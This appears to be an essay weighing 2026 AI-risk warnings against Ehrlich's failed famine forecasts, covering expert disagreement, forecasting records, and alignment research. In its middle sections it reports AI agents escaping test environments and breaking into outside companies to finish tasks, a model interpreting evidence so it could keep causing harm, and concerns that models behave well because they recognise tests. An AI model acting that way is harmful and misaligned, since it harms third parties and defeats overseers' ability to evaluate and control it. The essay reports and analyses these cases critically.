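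Prominent AI researchers also disagree publicly about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the methods behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023, which ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war, while LeCun dismisses it. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) have different doubts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. That would leave time for ordinary regulation and safety engineering.

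In 1968, most specialists in food and population did not share Ehrlich's forecast, but demographers largely kept their criticism to themselves. Many of the specialists closest to AI are worried, and their opponents disagree publicly. This is a fairly strong reason not to treat the AI warnings as another *Population Bomb*.

### Shared culture and commercial interest

One drawback of being close to the subject is that the people who know AI best also know one another. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges quotes this in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) and argues that an accountant with such ties to a company could not legally audit it. Kohout, who has built AI systems, thinks that ideologies common in the technology industry explain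 much of what its members believe (*Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, 2026).

Signatures on the employees' letter can differ greatly as evidence, as the signers' comments show. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher, cited tests by Song's own group in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works elsewhere, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. That is a sensible reason to sign, but it concerns what other people will think, so Schulman's signature is weaker evidence of danger than Song's. If the signatories' errors are even modestly correlated, 1,324 names may be no more informative than a handful of independent opinions.

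The effect of money is harder to judge. A company that says its product might overpower humanity is also saying that the product is very powerful. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports analysts' suspicions that Anthropic's disclosure of security incidents was partly marketing. But by late October Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*), and few investors want to hear that governments should slow the company down. Its warnings also haven't won over everyone who fears AI. In November the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, published a statement in which well-known figures condemned Anthropic for racing to build AI that improves itself (*Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026)).

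Shared culture and commercial interest are good reasons to ignore how many people sign warnings about AI. But they do little to support the comparison with Ehrlich, because he had neither worked on Indian farming nor stood to gain from selling grain.

### The forecasting record

AI researchers used to be badly overoptimistic. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) begins with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.

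Recent forecasts have mostly erred the other way, by underestimating AI progress. Benjamin Todd, who argued in early 2025 that AI might match human abilities by 2030, compared a year and a half of forecasts with what happened. He found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting world politics, underestimated progress the most.

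| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
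| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | AI had solved hundreds of important ones by October 2026 |
| Large effects on output and jobs | not yet (most forecasters) | not yet |

The heads of AI companies were the main group to predict progress too early, and they were only slightly off. Todd suggests that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. This helps to explain why AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict him. It counts only one success among five settled predictions, but it collects the most prominent ones, and three of the four failures were claims about what AI would do by the end of 2025. A prediction that comes true a year late counts as a failure there, although it may have been much closer than a forecast of 2054.

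Do good forecasts of what AI can do support forecasts of harm? The overpopulation case suggests that they support them only a little, since accurate population projections did not make the famine forecasts right. Warnings about AI combine two claims:

P(disaster) = P(very capable AI) × P(disaster, if AI is that capable)

Suppose that someone in 2024 put the chance of superhuman AI by 2036 at 20%, and the chance of disaster if it arrived at 10%. Their estimate of the chance of disaster from superhuman AI arriving by 2036 was then 2%. If rapid progress has since raised the 20% to 80%, that estimate rises to 8%. However fast AI improves, it can't exceed 10% unless the person also comes to think superhuman AI would be more dangerous, which they might well do, since faster progress leaves less time for safety research.

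Hinton predicted AI's abilities much better than their consequences, as many people did with population growth. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. AI became very good at reading scans, but hospitals still need radiologists because they do much more than read scans. Hinton has admitted that he was wrong about the job (Bolt 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*).

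Todd's findings are strong evidence against anyone who thinks that AI is mostly hype, and weak evidence for AI doom.

### Evidence of the danger itself

In 1967 nobody had to argue that famine was possible, because millions of people had died in famines within living memory. No AI has taken control from humanity, so the evidence that one could consists of smaller failures and arguments about what more capable systems would do.

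The most serious failures so far happened during security tests. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a test (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Anthropic then searched its records and disclosed four incidents. Its models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them online, and they attacked real systems.

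Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It withdrew that reading in a September assessment. Its researchers had rerun the worst incident from various points with clearer signs that the target was real, and the model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. They concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and was willing to do harm to finish a task. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

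The researchers found no sign that the models had hidden their actions, worked with other AIs or had any goal beyond finishing the exercise. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as serious. But Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the problem.

These incidents support one long-standing claim behind predictions of AI doom, that a system trained to achieve a goal will sometimes pursue it in harmful ways its makers didn't intend. They don't support the further claim that such systems will develop aims of their own and conceal them until they can take over.

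Outside reviewers have been only partly reassuring. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (a model's tendency to act against its makers' intentions). They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic had raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

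AI's limited ability is a poor long-term safeguard because companies are working hard to remove the limits, and nobody has a good substitute yet. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to escape human control, and that the risk is hard to bound even a few months ahead.

The cases are quite alike in how far the predictions go beyond the evidence. Ehrlich had good evidence of hunger but poor evidence that hundreds of millions of people would die of it within ten years. People who fear AI likewise have good evidence of reckless behaviour but poor evidence that it will end in extinction, and the gap between the two is wider than it was for Ehrlich. The public reaction also depends on a few striking events, much as the famine forecasts depended on two failed monsoons. All of this favours the sceptics,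 but only to a degree, because, as Cotra points out, a lack of measurements is not evidence of safety.

### What would correct a mistake?

When food is scarce, its price rises, which rewards anyone who can supply more of it. Suppliers can respond to that price without having read or believed a famine forecast.

For AI, the nearest thing to a price is what customers will pay. A business doesn't want software that deletes its files or breaks into other companies, so developers have a reason to fix faults that customers can see. They have much less reason to fix a fault that appears only once a system is powerful enough to cause a disaster. Most of the harm from such a disaster would also fall on people who aren't their customers. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training makes models safer or only teaches them to do well on safety tests, and customers can't tell either.

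Fear could prompt people to respond to the dangers of AI, partly as rising prices prompt them to respond to food shortages. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused training, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later reported slowing some of it to improve safety. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Unlike a rising grain price, though, fear has this effect only if people take the danger seriously, so a sceptic who counts on society to react in time is relying on other people to be less sceptical.

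Competition makes it harder to slow AI development. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI companies' rival incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Axios describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all slowed down.

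That description assumes a company values winning more than it fears the danger. A company that was frightened enough would gladly slow down if it could be sure its rivals were slowing down too. Its problem would then be trust, which reliable inspection could solve. In their letter, the employees ask for tools of roughly this kind, but they don't exist yet.

Another point of comparison is whether people could repair the damage. The AI incidents so far have been about as recoverable as a failed harvest, since the companies could find out what had happened, tell the victims and tighten their security. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats some possible threats as irreversible and assesses them separately. Irving worries that researchers may not learn whether their methods work on smarter-than-human AI until it is too late to change them.

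Past alarms about resources proved false largely because rising prices led people to adapt and because they had time to correct their mistakes. AI may offer neither a price signal nor a second chance, and this difference weakens the sceptics' argument more than any other. The failures of 2026 are mildly encouraging because they were small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from.

### Could alignment research do what crop breeding did?

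Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their makers intend, is the obvious candidate for the role that the Green Revolution played. It faces a problem that plant breeders also faced. Wheat varieties bred at one latitude often failed at another, until Norman Borlaug began alternating successive generations between two very different places. Similarly, an AI model may behave well in the situations its developers trained it on and badly elsewhere.

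In "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model on cases that closely resembled a test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which looked unlike the test, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and stories about AIs that behave well, helped too. So some lessons do carry over to new situations, and teaching the reasons for good behaviour seems to work better than drilling the right answers. In the September assessment, adding more alignment training also reduced self-serving reasoning in cases that the model had not trained on.

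But in December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two statements are compatible, because the first is about some promising experiments on older models and the second is about the usual result.

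Crop breeding had advantages that alignment research lacks. Breeders could weigh the harvest, and a wheat plant can't tell that it is growing in a trial plot. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, in which case they could be behaving well because they are being tested. The breeders' problem also changed more slowly, since pests took several seasons to adapt. AI developers release a more capable model every few months, and methods that controlled the previous model may not work on it. But alignment researchers can run thousands of experiments in the time it takes wheat to ripen, and they can use AI to help.

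By May 1968 the new wheat had been in development for 25 years and had already transformed harvests in Mexico. Alignment research has no comparable record with systems more capable than people, because nobody has such a system to test it on. It is therefore risky to assume that a remedy will turn up because one did before. This difference matters less than it seems to, however, because hundreds of millions of people would very probably not have starved in the 1970s even without the new seeds. Ehrlich's main error was overestimating the danger. If fears about AI prove false, it may be for the same reason, and alignment research may deserve only part of the credit.

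### The accelerating curve returns

Some later theories about AI and economic growth resemble Heinz von Foerster's curve, which projected that the world's population would become infinite last month. Scott Alexander explained the connection in a 2019 essay, "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled". For most of history, more people meant more inventions, better inventions meant more food, and more food meant more people.

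A simple model shows why that loop produces such a strange curve. Let *N* be the population and *A* the level of technology. If everyone is equally likely to invent something useful, technology's growth rate is proportional to *N*. If the population always rises to the limit that technology can feed, as Malthus supposed, then *N* is proportional to *A* and grows at the same rate. So

growth rate of *N* = *kN*

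and therefore

*N* = 1 / (*k*(*T* − *t*))

where *t* is the year, *k* is a constant and *T* is the year in which the population becomes infinite. This is almost exactly the equation that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to the data.

The loop broke because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so extra wealth stopped producing extra inventors. Alexander argued that AI could restore the link between wealth and invention. If machines can do research, a richer economy can add researchers by buying more computers, without waiting for children to grow up.

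In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a more elaborate model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The model allowed for random ups and downs, and its median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman did not think output could really become infinite, and took the result as a sign that growth is less stable than it looks. He also showed that a version of the model with limited natural resources could end in collapse instead.

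Von Foerster's error was visible in the growth rate decades before it was visible in the population total, and the same check can be applied to the world economy. If the economy were following a curve like his that became infinite in 2047, it would grow by about 5% this year and by 10% in 2037. It has lately been growing by about 3%. Roodman's model allows for some slow years by chance, but so far AI has not restarted the feedback loop in the economy as a whole.

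A smaller loop could start sooner inside the AI companies, with AI improving the software that runs AI. Suppose that the first doubling of the software's efficiency takes a year, and that each doubling also doubles the amount of research that the AI can do. What happens next depends on how much harder each doubling is than the one before:

| Effort needed for each new doubling | Time taken by successive doublings (months) | Result |
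|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the last | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 … | infinitely many doublings within four years |
| 2 times the last | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | steady exponential growth |
| 2.5 times the last | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 … | progress slows down |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

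Even in the top row, growth would eventually slow. Experiments need chips and electricity, which software can't multiply. Any step that still needs a person would also hold up the rest. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. People might also choose to slow the research down, much as parents slowed population growth by choosing smaller families.

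The history of population forecasts shows that an accelerating curve is poor evidence that a transformation will come in any particular year. That history is a weaker argument against AI doom in general, which doesn't depend on infinite growth. AI could become more capable than people at a steady pace, and people would still face the same problem of controlling it, though with more time to work on it.
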